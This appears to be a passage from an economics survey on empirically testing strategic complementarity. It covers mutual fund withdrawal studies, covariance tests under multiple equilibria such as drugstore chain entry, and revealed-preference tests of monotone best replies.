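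Chen and colleagues used this difference to look for complementarity in 4,393 US equity funds between 1995 and 2005. If investors respond to one another, bad results should drive more money out of illiquid funds than out of liquid ones. Among funds that had done worse than the market benchmark, each further percentage point of monthly underperformance reduced the net flow of money by 0.27% of assets in liquid funds and 0.41% in illiquid ones.

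If bad results had the same direct effect in both kinds of fund, and liquid funds had no complementarity, the multiplier formula would give a slope of about one third for investors' best replies in illiquid funds. The assumptions are strong, but the estimate gives some idea of the size of the feedback.

The pattern also depends on who the other investors are. An investor who owns much of a fund has less reason to fear other people's withdrawals, as in the theory of large traders. Illiquidity added 0.20 to the response to bad results in funds held mostly by small investors, but only 0.02 in funds held mostly by institutions.

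Chen and colleagues found that large investors reacted more strongly to bad results in illiquid funds than in liquid ones when small investors held most of the fund, but not when other institutions did. This helps to rule out the possibility that illiquid funds attract more nervous customers. Bad results also did not predict future losses better in illiquid funds. Chen and colleagues checked this in closed-end funds too, where investors cannot cause losses by withdrawing money.

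Chen and colleagues show how total withdrawals change as a fund's results get worse, so their evidence concerns equilibrium outcomes and reveals individual best replies only indirectly. It supports the idea that complementarity amplifies a change. Poor results affect everyone in the fund, however, so the study does not show what happens when one player's parameter changes. They describe their work as a joint test of complementarity and the global game model, because they used that model to obtain a unique prediction.

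Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found a similar pattern in corporate bond funds. Withdrawals responded more to bad results when a fund's assets were less liquid and when the whole market was less liquid.

### Testing for complements when there may be several equilibria

If a game may have several equilibria, researchers often don't know which one the players in each market have chosen. In *Estimation of games with ordered actions* (2016), Aradillas-López and Gandhi turned this difficulty into a source of evidence. Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang had developed a test for yes-or-no decisions in 2012, and Aradillas-López and Gandhi extended it to actions such as the number of shops to open.

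Suppose two firms decide whether to enter each of many markets that look identical to the researcher, and each firm's private information is independent of the other's. If the firms play the same equilibrium in every market, their entry decisions are also independent. If each enters with probability 0.2, both enter in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of markets.

Now suppose there is another equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability 0.8, and half the markets are in each equilibrium. Each firm enters half of all markets, so if their decisions were independent, both would enter 25% of them. Both actually enter 34%, the average of 4% and 64%, so the covariance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. It is positive because, when actions are complements, each firm enters more often in the equilibrium in which its rival does. If the actions were substitutes, and one firm entered with probability 0.8 and the other with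 0.2 in one equilibrium and the reverse in the other, both would enter 16% of markets and the covariance would be −0.09.

For more general games, Aradillas-López and Gandhi summarize the other players' actions in an index that is higher when those actions discourage the player from doing more. Their restriction is that, among markets with the same observed conditions, the covariance between this index and the event that the player's action is at most y cannot be negative for any level y.

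If every market is in the same equilibrium, as when the game has only one, the covariance is zero and cannot be used to infer the direction of the players' responses. The test can also mislead if the firms know something about a market that the researcher does not, since a hidden advantage would attract both firms.

Ignoring observed conditions can be just as misleading. Aradillas-López and Gandhi studied how many shops CVS, Walgreens and Rite Aid, the three largest US drugstore chains, opened in local markets. The chains took business from one another, but this effect was weaker in larger markets, which helps to explain why they tended to enter the same ones. A researcher who ignored market size might conclude that their decisions were complements. Like the Belgian estimates, these results concern how firms respond to one another, not how an equilibrium moved after a change. *Inference in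 ordered response games with complete information* (Aradillas-López and Rosen, 2022) develops a method for games in which players know one another's payoffs.

Another approach is to test whether rising best replies could have produced the observed choices. In *A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity*, Quah and Shirai (2015) looked for the exact restrictions that rising best replies place on behaviour. Suppose a firm opens two shops when its rival has three, and three shops when its rival has one, although it could have opened either number each time. Under the single-crossing property, this is possible only if the firm was indifferent between two and three shops on both occasions.

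Researchers rarely see the same firms make many such choices, so Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2025), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, developed a test that allows for unobserved differences between players. The test covers both complements and substitutes, and it requires no formula for payoffs and no assumption about which equilibrium players choose. Lazzati and colleagues applied an earlier version to firms' decisions to enter markets.

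Such data can contradict the theory. For example, suppose two banks in each town decide whether to adopt a payment system, and each bank finds the system more attractive if the other adopts it. Some towns subsidize adoption, and the banks are otherwise similar across towns. In 60% of the towns without a subsidy, bank 1 adopts alone. Those banks find the system worthwhile even when bank 2 doesn't adopt, so with a subsidy they would adopt whatever bank 2 did. Bank 1 should therefore adopt in at least 60% of the subsidized towns, whichever equilibrium each town is in. If it adopted in only 50%, and chance could not explain the gap, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

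This comparison measures how behaviour changes with a parameter, which the covariance test does not. But a share above 60% would not prove that the banks' actions are complements, because the subsidy could have the same effect even if the banks ignored each other.
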